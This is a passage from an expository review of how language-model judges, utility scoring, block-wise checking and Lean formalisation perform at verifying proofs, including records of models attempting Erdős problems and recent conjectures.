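| FirstProof-Eval, research questions | gpt-oss-120b | 64% | 42% | 38% |
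| FirstProof-Eval, research questions | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 40% | – |

OSVERIFY beat voting every time, but it still accepted about two in five wrong solutions on the research questions in FirstProof-Eval, which is the most relevant result for open problems. That dataset has 94 solutions to First Proof's February and June questions, 35 of them correct.

The Putnam results may overstate the judge's ability. All 50 correct solutions are official ones, while models wrote all 58 wrong ones, so a judge could do well partly by recognising human writing. This could also explain why training helped most on this set and not at all on Hard2Verify, where models wrote every solution. Nie and colleagues explain the Hard2Verify result differently. The untrained judge already confirmed nearly all the real errors that the search found, and training could not help it confirm errors that the search missed.

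The researchers also chose each method's voting threshold using the test solutions, which nobody could do on a new problem. When they set the thresholds on separate Putnam solutions, OSVERIFY still rejected 45 of the 58 wrong ones, as in the example at the start. Voting rejected none, because the only threshold that kept wrongly rejected correct solutions within the 5% limit accepted every solution. They did not repeat this check on the research questions. With 35 correct solutions, the 5% limit allows only one to be wrongly rejected, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%.

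The two approaches would leave an expert with very different amounts to read. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are correct and each judge keeps its measured error rates. UQ's best setting would pass about 59 answers, five of them correct, so the expert would read about 12 answers for each correct one and miss 15 correct answers. OSVERIFY with gpt-oss-120b would pass about 431, 19 of them correct, so the expert would read about 23 for each correct one but miss only one. These figures come from different models and tests, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show which method is better.

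### One missing lemma, two verdicts

Whether an error is "substantial" depends on instructions that Nie and colleagues wrote separately for each set of problems. Suppose line 4 of the card-game answer read: "At most n further moves merge the two halves. Compare the front cards of the halves, place the smaller one next, and repeat." This gives the claim and a way to prove it but omits the lemma that placing a card never disturbs the ones already placed.

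For Hard2Verify, the judge follows the standard of a rigorous olympiad solution. Even when the strategy is clear, a missing argument is substantial if it is nontrivial and the required result depends on it. The lemma is nontrivial because cards that cross the middle can push others out of order, so the judge should reject the solution.

The FirstProof-Eval judge follows the more lenient rule described earlier, under which even a hard missing lemma counts as minor if the solution gives a coherent route that nobody has refuted. The same solution should therefore pass unless someone finds a row of cards for which the method fails.

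The second standard is especially lenient on open problems. When nobody has explored the route, it has no known obstacles, so the judge has to treat an unproved lemma as minor. The judge could still reject "by a standard argument" in the original line 4 because it gives no route, but adding one plausible sentence about the method might change the verdict.

The instructions also affect what the error rates mean. People labelled the FirstProof-Eval solutions as valid or invalid. If they rejected a proof for a missing lemma but the judge followed its instructions and accepted it, that counts as a false positive. Some of the 42% may therefore reflect different standards rather than missed errors. Hard2Verify's lower figures aren't directly comparable, because its judge was instructed to reject such gaps.

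An answer can contain a real, nontrivial mistake and still reach the right conclusion. Nie and colleagues ran OSVERIFY, using stronger commercial models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found errors in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A reader who wants to know whether to believe a conclusion and an editor who wants a correct paper would need different thresholds. Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms OSVERIFY also raised.

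### Grading with and without a reference solution

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared language models' grading with and without the official solution. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors designed to lose a certain number of points. This produced 48 flawed solutions, which two experts graded from 0 to 7.

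The researchers measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade much more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%.

In the main comparison, none of the 14 models reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, even when they had both the official solution and the marking scheme. Without that material, which a judge of an open problem never has, the best model reached 0.53.

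The models often graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, even with the official solution available and a majority vote over 16 attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly too strict. Repeated grading made the results more stable but improved agreement only a little, which fits the results of extra votes in UQ.

Some small models judged answers better without the official solution. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the solution and invented details instead, so a reference helps only if the judge understands it.

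The researchers also built a grader in which a model first writes a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each defence is, and the program concentrates on the grades that look promising or remain uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose to 0.63, from 0.45 under majority voting, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose to 0.57, from 0.30. But the method compares each defence with the official solution, so it can't grade answers to open problems. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a future version might first draft an outline of the expected proof. On an open problem, a wrong outline could mislead the grader.

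The results without the official solution may still overstate how well these models would judge something new. The problems and their solutions have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. The planted errors are also in otherwise correct proofs, whereas a failed attempt at an open problem may not be based on a correct proof at all.

### What changes when nobody knows the answer

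The case for applying judges' scores to open problems depends on how well those scores hold up across different sets of questions. Nie and colleagues tested their judges on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers and found accuracy similar to that on the exam. OSVERIFY's judge, trained only on competition problems, also did slightly better than the untrained judge on research questions. But people had already answered all of these questions, so the tests show that performance carries over between different kinds of problems with withheld answers, but not that it carries over to open problems.

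Judging also seems to get harder as problems approach research level. With OSVERIFY, GPT-5 mini accepted 14% to 17% of wrong solutions to competition problems but 40% of wrong solutions to research questions. The grading instructions for the research questions were more lenient, which may explain part of the increase. The research solutions were also much longer, as answers to open problems tend to be.

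A judge may also be able to solve the problem itself when the answer is withheld. On the exam, o3 could answer about one question in five, and for those it could compare its own answer with the one it was judging. Nie and colleagues reduced this advantage by using weaker judges, but even a weak model may have read papers that use the same technique. An open problem may need a technique that appears in no paper. To separate judging from solving, researchers could report error rates only for the questions that the judge fails to answer on its own.

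The exam also differs in its scoring, which counts an attempt as correct even if it reaches the right short answer by bad reasoning. Readers of an answer to an open problem have nothing to compare the conclusion with, so they need the reasoning to be sound. A judge's score on short answers doesn't show whether it would notice handwaving in an argument for a true conclusion.

The kinds of mistakes can change too. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to new research in theoretical physics. For 43 of its problems, they changed a condition in a published paper and asked what followed, so the model had to work out which of the paper's arguments still applied. A model couldn't find the full answer by recalling the paper, but the researchers had reference solutions, so these are still problems with withheld answers.

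Zhang and colleagues compared five models' answers with and without algebra and search tools. The models got 123 question parts wrong through calculation errors without tools, and 67 with them. Conceptual errors barely changed, going from 70 parts to 75, so their share of all errors rose from 24% to 36%. Missing or unsupported arguments remained common, with 50 cases. The two conditions differed in more than access to tools, so the tools may not explain the whole change. Still, a judge could score higher on answers full of wrong arithmetic than on answers whose arithmetic a computer has already checked.

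Many of those answers were also nearly right. On a separate set of 63 problems that asked models to derive published results, 78 of the 133 incomplete answers missed only one part. A judge that relies on an overall impression could easily accept such an answer, even though the missing part might be the argument the conclusion depends on.

When people use a judge to choose among many attempts, its approval means less than its measured precision suggests, because the reader sees only the attempt that passed. If a judge accepts 5.5% of wrong answers, as UQ's best setting did, and a model makes 20 independent wrong attempts at an open problem, there is about a 68% chance that at least one will pass. OSVERIFY accepted 42% of wrong answers on research questions, and at that rate three such attempts are enough for an 80% chance. Attempts by one model are rarely independent, so the true figures may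 be lower.

OSVERIFY has also helped with problems that were open at the time. Nie and colleagues used it inside a system that proved three previously unproved statements in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. OSVERIFY accepted the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them. The researchers also report that it contributed to a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. It found a mistake in an earlier version of that paper that both people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that a model judge can be right about new mathematics, but they don't give an error rate, because the researchers don't say how many wrong proofs it accepted or how many correct ones it rejected along the way.

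A direct test would record a judge's verdicts on open problems now and score them once experts have settled the answers. UQ's website already publishes models' answers and the judges' verdicts alongside human reviews. To measure recall as well as precision, experts would also have to read a random sample of the rejected answers. If one in a hundred answers is correct, they would have to read about 3,000 to find 30 that are.

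## Methods that make a vague step explicit

A judge that reads "by a standard argument" has to guess whether such an argument exists. Some researchers avoid the guess by using a test that an empty phrase would fail. The least strict test is whether the argument helps a model solve related problems. Stricter methods split a proof into blocks with stated assumptions, or require a named rule for every step. The strictest is formalisation, where a computer checks the whole proof. Passing a stricter test is better evidence that an argument is sound, but stricter tests can be applied to fewer open problems.

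### Using an answer to solve related problems

A correct solution usually contains a method that works on similar problems. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a score called *consequence-based utility*. They show a model the original problem and one proposed solution, then have it try related questions whose answers they know, many times each. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the related questions, so computing it doesn't require the answer to the original problem.

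In one example, the original question reduces to counting the 11,504 "left cells" of a symmetry group called D₈. A wrong solution starts with the same reduction but uses a count of a different kind of object, which gives 170. The related question is to find the corresponding number for another group, E₇, for which the answer is known. A model that copies the wrong solution will count the wrong objects again and miss that answer.

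To test the score, mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems and 122 variants, with a solution to each. The researchers paid about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. For each original, they also collected nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. They then used the same model as a judge, which read each solution and rated it from 1 to 10, and as a solver, which used the solution to attempt the related questions. The model ran 64 times per solution in each role.

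| Model | Top-ranked solution is correct: judge | Same: utility | Correct solution outscores a wrong one: judge | Same: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

Utility beat judging on both measures for all four models, but the mix was favourable because about half of the solutions to each problem were correct. If only one in a hundred were correct and gpt-oss-120b separated correct from wrong solutions equally well, an average of about 20 wrong solutions would outrank the correct one under utility, and about 28 under judging.

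Utility scoring improved on judging most for human-written solutions. When gpt-oss-120b acted as a judge, it scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on 49% of problems. With utility scoring, the figure was 83%. Experts often write short sketches, and Son and colleagues suspect that length and conventional formatting affect judges' scores. Even a short hint gets a high utility score if the solver can use it.

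Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b, acting as a judge, had rated above average but that scored below average on utility. GPT-5 Pro proposed labels for the faults, and a doctoral student in mathematics confirmed them. In 80 solutions (71%), missing steps made the argument impossible to reconstruct. Incorrect reasoning appeared in 77 (69%), and 35 (31%) relied on an outside result without deriving it or stating its conditions. One solution claimed that every tree (a connected network without loops) can be built from a smaller tree by adding a point in one of two ways. Both ways give the new point at most two connections, but the centre of a star-shaped tree can have three or more.

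The researchers chose these 112 cases because the utility score was right and the judge was wrong. The counts therefore show which faults the judge missed, but not how often the utility score is too low for a correct solution that skips steps.

### Wrong answers that still help

A wrong solution can also score well on utility. Depending on the model, 8% to 14% of wrong solutions had a utility above the average for their problem. Models acting as judges did worse. Two of the Qwen models rated 53% of wrong solutions above average. But fewer correct solutions scored well on utility than with a judge. With Qwen3-235B, 52% of the correct solutions by language models were above average on utility, compared with 90% when the same model acted as a judge.

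A wrong solution can pass if the related questions don't depend on its faulty step. For example, the answer to the original card game never proves the merge in line 4. If the related question is about a card game in which moves never disturb other cards, halving the row and merging the halves works, so the answer would still help a model solve it. A correct solution can also fail if it depends on a trick that works for only one problem.

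The related questions also have to be the right difficulty. If the solver can answer them without help, even a useless solution scores high, and if they are too hard, even a perfect one scores low. On a set of competition problems with close variants, gpt-oss-20b's top-ranked solution was correct 94% of the time when the model ranked solutions by judging them directly, and 86% when it ranked them by how much they helped it solve the variants. Son and colleagues think those problems were too easy for the utility score to be informative.

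For an open problem, someone would have to write related questions with known answers. Son and colleagues tried having models produce them from published theorems, and utility again did much better than judging. But models also answered those questions and labelled the solutions, so this is weak evidence. The researchers leave tests on open problems to future work. In science, past experiments might supply related questions, but in philosophy even related questions rarely have agreed answers.

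### Splitting a proof into blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep a proof in ordinary language but give it the structure of a formal one. Their method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and its proof, and names the other blocks it uses. No chain of blocks may lead back to its starting point, which rules out circular arguments.
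2. The model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences.
3. It checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it depends on are correct.
4. It reviews the objections to all the blocks and decides which ones count as errors in the original proof.

In the card-game answer, line 4 would become a block with the premise that each half is in order, the conclusion that n further moves merge them, and the proof "by a standard argument". The checker would have nothing else to assess in that block, so the missing proof would be harder to overlook than in a page of fluent text.

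In a successful run on an olympiad problem, the solution proved that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative, but later used this result as though all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewrite put the proved result next to the step that used it, and the checker detected the mismatch.

Barkallah and colleagues expect short blocks to help because language models get worse at a task as their input grows. They prove that if every block is short and the blocks aren't nested too deeply, each check needs only a limited amount of text, however long the whole proof is. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checks are correct, and it assumes that a suitable rewrite already exists.

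The test closest to open problems, FirstProofGradingBench, uses the June solutions that First Proof's specialists refereed. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs had many errors and kept only the solutions on which all the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 separate errors. One is a passage that asserts, without calculation, that an operation on matroids reverses a certain relation. To get credit, a checker has to quote the flawed passage and say what is wrong with it.

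GPT-5.5 also served as the checker. It could search the web, but not GitHub or First Proof's website. Its instructions were to check definitions and cited results, look for counterexamples, and check that the proof addressed the original question. The last check could catch an unstated change to the problem.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Checking the blocks | 66% | 77% |

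Precision here is the share of reported errors that match one the referees found. Checking the blocks caught about 16 of the 24 errors, and reading the whole proof caught about 13. This three-error difference could be chance. Repeating the block checks raised recall to 71%, while repeating the whole-proof reading barely helped.

These scores also depend heavily on GPT-5.5, which compiled the list of errors, searched for them, and decided which of its reports matched the list. The researchers treat the list as complete, but a referee who finds a fatal flaw may not look for all the others, so some reports counted as false alarms may be right. The benchmark has only three correct proofs, too few to measure how often the method wrongly flags sound work.

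A larger test used 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later announced. Checking the blocks with GPT-5.4 mini found more of these errors and raised fewer false alarms than reading the whole paper. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on competition problems, removing one part at a time. Splitting a solution into its original steps and checking each one separately didn't help much. This approach needed six runs, about 56 model calls per solution, to find as many errors as a single reading of the whole solution. Rewriting the proof into blocks helped even when the model read the rewrite in one go, so the benefit seems to come partly from stating premises and conclusions explicitly. Without the final review, the method did worse than an ordinary judge.

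The rewrite is also risky because a model that can fill a gap in the proof may do so without flagging it. The instructions forbid the model to repair the proof or add justifications, and the second step checks for such changes. Removing that check lowered performance only slightly, which suggests either that unfaithful rewrites were rare or that the check missed many of them.

A block can still contain a handwave under this method, because a model decides whether the block's proof is good enough. Barkallah and colleagues expect the method to work in empirical sciences as well but have tested it only on mathematics. A writer could list the premises of a policy argument this way, and the list might expose a hidden one, but in many blocks it would still be a matter of judgement whether the conclusion follows.

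### A language in which every step names its rule

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) removes that judgement by using a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt. Each step gives a formula, the rule that produces it, and the earlier formulas the rule applies to. A program checks the proof and rejects any step justified "by a standard argument", because that isn't one of the rules. It also rejects circular proofs, because a step can use only what earlier steps have established.

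Their benchmark, ProofGrid, includes tasks in which part of a proof is missing. In one, the researchers hide between 30% and 90% of the formulas, rule names and other components in 300 correct proofs. The model has to decide whether the gaps can be filled to make the proof valid and, if so, fill them. For example, if a visible line is "A or not A" and cites the rule that every statement is either true or false, the hidden formula to which the rule applies must be A.

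This is like asking someone what "by a standard argument" stands for, except that a program can check the reply. But all 300 proofs can be completed, so the task doesn't test whether a model can recognise a gap that can't be filled, which it may face on open problems. In another task, models supply missing steps in chains of equations and report how confident they are. Many were overconfident, so a model's confidence that it has filled a gap is not a reliable reason to accept the result.

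Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that a model may include an invalid inference in a long proof, then correctly call it invalid when shown that inference alone. This supports checking blocks separately. But models can also judge the same fault differently in different proofs. For example, one rule turns "not (P and Q)" into "not P, or not Q", so "not (not A and C)" becomes "not not A, or not C". Some proofs jump straight to "A, or not C", which is true but skips the step that removes the double negative. GPT-5 flagged this shortcut in at least three proofs and accepted it in another.

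Models did badly at checking long proofs in this language, even though an ordinary program can check every step. The researchers took 50 correct proofs, averaging 216 nested subarguments each, and put one error into nine of them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged whether a proof had an error 69% of the time, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. Calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. These four models are no longer the strongest, and people don't normally write proofs this way. Still, the proofs contained no vague language or specialist knowledge, so removing both isn't enough to make a model reliable at checking a long argument.

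A language this small handles only combinations of "and", "or", "not" and "if", along with simple equations. Most mathematics needs a richer language, including the claim that one constant works for every row of cards.

### What becomes visible in Lean

To express that claim in Lean, someone has to define the game and S(n), then state that there is a number C such that S(n) ≤ C·n for every n. In a proof of this statement, the writer has to choose C before n appears. Choosing C = log₂ n therefore produces an error message, so the finished proof can't contain the contradiction between lines 1 and 5. Line 7 can't be included in the proof until someone defines "linearity".

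Line 4 becomes a separate statement that n moves are enough to merge two ordered halves. A writer who can't prove it can put the word "sorry" where the proof would go. Lean then gives a warning but processes the rest of the file as though the statement were proved, so anyone can find the gap and still check the other steps. The word doesn't show how serious the gap is, because it looks the same whether it replaces a routine calculation or the whole difficulty of the problem.

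*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models fail when they write proofs in Lean. The benchmark has 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, which deals with limits, continuity and integrals. Half are undergraduate exercises, and half come mainly from doctoral qualifying exams. A proof counts only if Lean accepts it without errors, it contains no "sorry", and the model hasn't altered the theorem. GPT-5.5 was the best model on the undergraduate theorems and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for best on the doctoral ones. Given eight attempts at each theorem, it proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones.

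The researchers sorted random samples of failed proofs from three models into four categories. Two correspond to faults that are hard to detect in prose:

- *Library hallucinations* are references to definitions or theorems that don't exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library, or that the model names incorrectly. In prose, someone has to look up an invented theorem, but here Lean reports an unknown name. Some of these errors are harmless slips, where the theorem exists but the model left out part of its name.
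- *Incomplete proofs* contain "sorry" or leave some goal unproved. According to Pu and colleagues, models sometimes insert "sorry" to get past a large logical leap. In other cases, they call an automatic tool that isn't powerful enough for the step.

The remaining categories are *type errors*, such as using one kind of number where Lean requires another, and *syntax errors*. They have more to do with Lean than with the argument.

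Library hallucinations and incomplete proofs together accounted for 80 of the sampled undergraduate failures by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 82 of those by DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. On the doctoral theorems, the numbers were 78 and 62. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 80 incomplete proofs on the doctoral theorems. These counts don't measure deliberate handwaving, because incomplete proofs also include failed uses of automatic tools. But Lean rejected the proof in every case, whereas a reader might have accepted a smooth sentence at the same point.

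### The cost of formalisation

A failure in Lean doesn't show that the underlying argument is wrong. Pu and colleagues also asked three models to prove the same theorems in ordinary language, and GPT-5.5 graded the results. The table shows how many of the 100 theorems each model proved with one attempt in prose and with 32 attempts in Lean.

| Model | Undergraduate, prose | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, prose | Doctoral, Lean |
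|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

A model graded the prose proofs, so it may have accepted some with gaps. But even if half of GLM-5.1's undergraduate proofs were wrong, 45 would be right, compared with one in Lean. Pu and colleagues conclude that these models' main difficulty is expressing their reasoning in Lean. A reader who rejected every answer that a model couldn't formalise would therefore reject most of the sound ones too. The benchmark scored separate attempts, so its results are weak evidence about systems that use Lean's error messages to revise a proof.

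A further obstacle in research mathematics is that a Lean proof can use only concepts that somebody has defined in Lean. Barkallah and colleagues note that the libraries are far from covering modern research, and that formalising research can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI. Just stating a theorem about von Neumann algebras, the subject of one question in First Proof's June batch, may first require a large body of definitions.

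*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, describes Theo, a system that writes a definition when a paper uses a concept that Mathlib lacks. Theo then tries to prove small results that should hold if the definition is right. A person can inspect the definition before Theo attempts the main proof, which matters because a mistake in a definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

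### A checked proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the exact statement in the file, but not that this statement is what people meant. In the card game, a translator could easily swap two phrases and write "for every n there is a number C such that S(n) ≤ C·n". This allows a different C for each n, so C = S(n)/n always works and the proof takes one line. Lean would accept that proof, but the original question would still be open.

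Such mistakes are common enough to matter. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants flagged 4,833 possible problems and mechanically confirmed 398. They included false statements, theorems that were true only because their conditions could never hold, and added assumptions that made the system inconsistent. The survey also cites a benchmark in which translation turned invalid arguments into provable statements with a different meaning. A model that silently repairs a claim while translating it can therefore hide an error that a careful reader of the original would have caught.

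A careless check can miss even the "sorry" marker. Some automatic graders confirm that the file compiles and search its text for forbidden words. The survey reports that such checks can let through proofs that depend on hidden assumptions, including "sorryAx", the assumption behind "sorry". A stricter check examines every assumption the finished proof depends on. Readers also need to check which claims the file covers, since a writer may formalise only part of a paper, as OpenAI did with some of the manuscripts it released in October 2026.

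Checking the formal statement is much less work than checking the proof. For MA-ProofBench, three experts who hadn't written the statement each translated it back into ordinary mathematics and looked for missing or weakened conditions. The researchers accepted the statement only if at least two of the experts approved it. This works for textbook exercises, where everyone knows what the theorem means, but the original wording of an open problem may be unclear.

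Problem 728 on the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems was a case of this kind. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where factorials are products such as 5! = 5·4·3·2·1. For example, with a = 6, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 1, and 6!·5! = 86,400 goes into 10!·1! = 3,628,800 exactly 42 times. Without further conditions, the question has trivial answers. If a, b and n are all equal, the two products are the same and the gap is n. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such examples, but the website's statement of the problem didn't make clear how.

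Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had turned it into Lean. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but participants in the website's forum weren't sure it was the intended one. They discussed the wording and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

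The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the participants had settled on. The reply was yes, and Aristotle produced a second Lean proof on 6 January. In the version that Sothanaphan presents, a and b must lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, where ε is any fixed number between 0 and ½. This excludes the trivial examples, because a and b can no longer equal n. The theorem is that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many choices of a, b and n give a gap between C₁·log n and C₂·log n.

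A stricter check in Lean would have found no missing step in the first proof. People noticed the difficulty by comparing the formal statement with what Erdős might have wanted. Because he died in 1996, they settled it by agreeing on a version. That version can also be improved. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the same method gives much larger gaps.

Participants had to check separately whether the result was new. A search of earlier work found no solution, but when they asked Carl Pomerance, who had studied similar questions, he said that extending his own published argument should give a similar result. He soon wrote up this extension, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof.

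The Lean proof was also hard for people to read. Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to turn a simplified version into ordinary mathematics, then checked and rewrote the text by hand. He warns that the rewritten text, which Lean has not checked, may still contain mistakes.

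## Records from problems that were open

Successes like Problem 728 can't show how often models' answers to open problems hold up unless we also know how many problems the models tried. Four records from 2026 include this number: a Google DeepMind study of 700 Erdős problems, a random sample of 200 recent conjectures, a benchmark of 68 hard Erdős conjectures, and OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts.

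### From 700 problems to 13 answers

In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave its research agent Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, all 700 problems still listed as open on mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Aletheia screened its own answers, and mathematicians graded those that passed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at each stage.

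| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 12 were ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Most of the graders weren't specialists in the relevant area, so they first quickly cut the list to 27 candidates, which a smaller group of experts then read closely. The researchers admit that the quick round may have produced less reliable judgements. They didn't grade the 488 answers that Aletheia rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were correct.

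Fifty of Aletheia's answers were mathematically valid but relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, and that interpretation often had a trivial solution. Sometimes Erdős or the website had left out a condition. More often, a term had two accepted meanings, and Aletheia hadn't been given the one the website used.

Problem 654 shows how much can depend on one condition. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia answered no and gave a counterexample. It put half of the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical line, with the points on each line in pairs at equal distances on either side of the crossing. A point on one line is equally far from both members of any pair on the other, so no point has more than about three quarters of n different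 distances to the others.

This counterexample answers the question on the website, but other papers had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules it out. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues count the answer among the 13, but only as a partial solution.

Comparing an answer with the published question doesn't always reveal such a mismatch. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

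Most of the 13 answers weren't new either. In five cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In four more, it produced its own argument, but people later found an earlier solution. One of those earlier solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. The other four answers may be new, though two are partial. The team had once counted nine such answers, but the first public version of the paper gave five and the revision of 5 February gives four. Every reduction came from the search for earlier work, which took the experts longer than checking the proofs.

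Part of the problem is the website's label "open", which in practice means that at least one mathematician searched for a published solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had already reported published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't mark as solved. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They think none of the four apparently new answers would merit a research paper by itself.

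### A "standard" step that divided the graders

One of the four, on problem 1051, led to a dispute like the one a reader might have over line 4 of the card-game answer. The problem asks whether certain infinite sums must be irrational. Aletheia justified an important deduction with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four of the five mathematicians who graded the answer thought the step was standard enough to accept. The fifth thought it was not rigorous enough and marked the answer wrong.

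The graders debated the point and still didn't agree, so the team replaced the answer with one from another run. Kevin Barreto later formalised the solution in Lean, so the theorem is true. That doesn't settle whether the phrase in the original answer was an acceptable gap, because the graders disagreed about how much an author may leave out.

Aletheia's answer to problem 1040, which has two parts, contains a harmless gap in the first part and a fatal one in the second. The first part uses a general fact about countable sets without proving or citing it, but the fact is true and the graders could supply a textbook reference. The second part cites a recent paper whose result holds only under extra assumptions that the problem doesn't make. A tool that flags uncited claims would have flagged the first part and missed the error in the second.

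A faulty citation can be harmless too. For problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem with the wrong exponents, and the graders couldn't find it. A similar theorem in another paper by the same mathematicians was enough to repair the proof.

### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

Erdős problems come from one man's interests and cover only some areas of mathematics. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) wanted a sample of what mathematicians are conjecturing now. They collected conjectures from recent preprints, used models to remove those that no longer looked open, then randomly selected 200 of the remaining papers and took one conjecture from each.

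Three OpenAI models then tried to prove or refute the conjectures. Each later model received only the still unresolved conjectures, along with the earlier attempts.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 |

Together, the models proposed 125 resolutions, at a median cost of between 41 cents and $1.71 per attempt. A new instance of the model that had written each resolution reviewed it, with access to the full source paper, and about 105 resolutions (84%) passed. The researchers looked through the reviews for obvious problems but didn't check the mathematics, and no expert verified any of the resolutions.

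The 84% is the share of resolutions in which the model found no fatal fault when reviewing its own kind of work, not the share that are correct. Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of correct resolutions and 50% of wrong ones. It would accept 84% overall if 76% were correct. If it instead accepted 80% of wrong resolutions, it would accept the same 84% overall when only 27% were correct. Nobody has measured the reviewer's error rates on these conjectures, so the 84% is compatible with either case.

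The reviewer may also miss the same kinds of mistakes that the solver misses. All 17 resolutions from GPT-6 Astra Pro, the strongest model, passed review. It may have made fewer mistakes, or it may have made mistakes that another copy of the same model couldn't detect.

Repeated reviews can also miss an error, as they did with the Manin constant paper. Liu (2026) describes another case in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof about two constructions in representation theory, then repaired it after OSVERIFY found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVERIFY then found another error that broke it. Liu helped build OSVERIFY and so has reason to choose cases where it does well.

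### Counterexamples that exploit loose wording

A review for correctness can also pass an answer that nobody wanted. Some of the counterexamples were suspiciously simple. The models used a ring of five points, or even a single point, to refute conjectures about networks, and they used the trivial group, which has only one element, to refute a conjecture in number theory. Mathematicians who state a conjecture usually expect readers to exclude such cases without being told.

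The models were told to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended. But when Jenne and colleagues had models review the counterexamples that passed the first check, the reviewers attributed a significant portion of those from the first two attempts to imprecise wording. One reviewer wrote that a counterexample seemed to exploit a missing hypothesis and didn't refute the intended geometric conjecture. These classifications also come from models, so the exact counts are uncertain.

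The answers often stated the problem explicitly. Some included a paragraph headed "Scope", which said that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and listed changes to the wording that would exclude it, so a reader could see what the answer had and hadn't achieved. When a conjecture comes from a recent preprint, its authors can also say which version they meant, but for an Erdős problem, people have to infer this from his papers.

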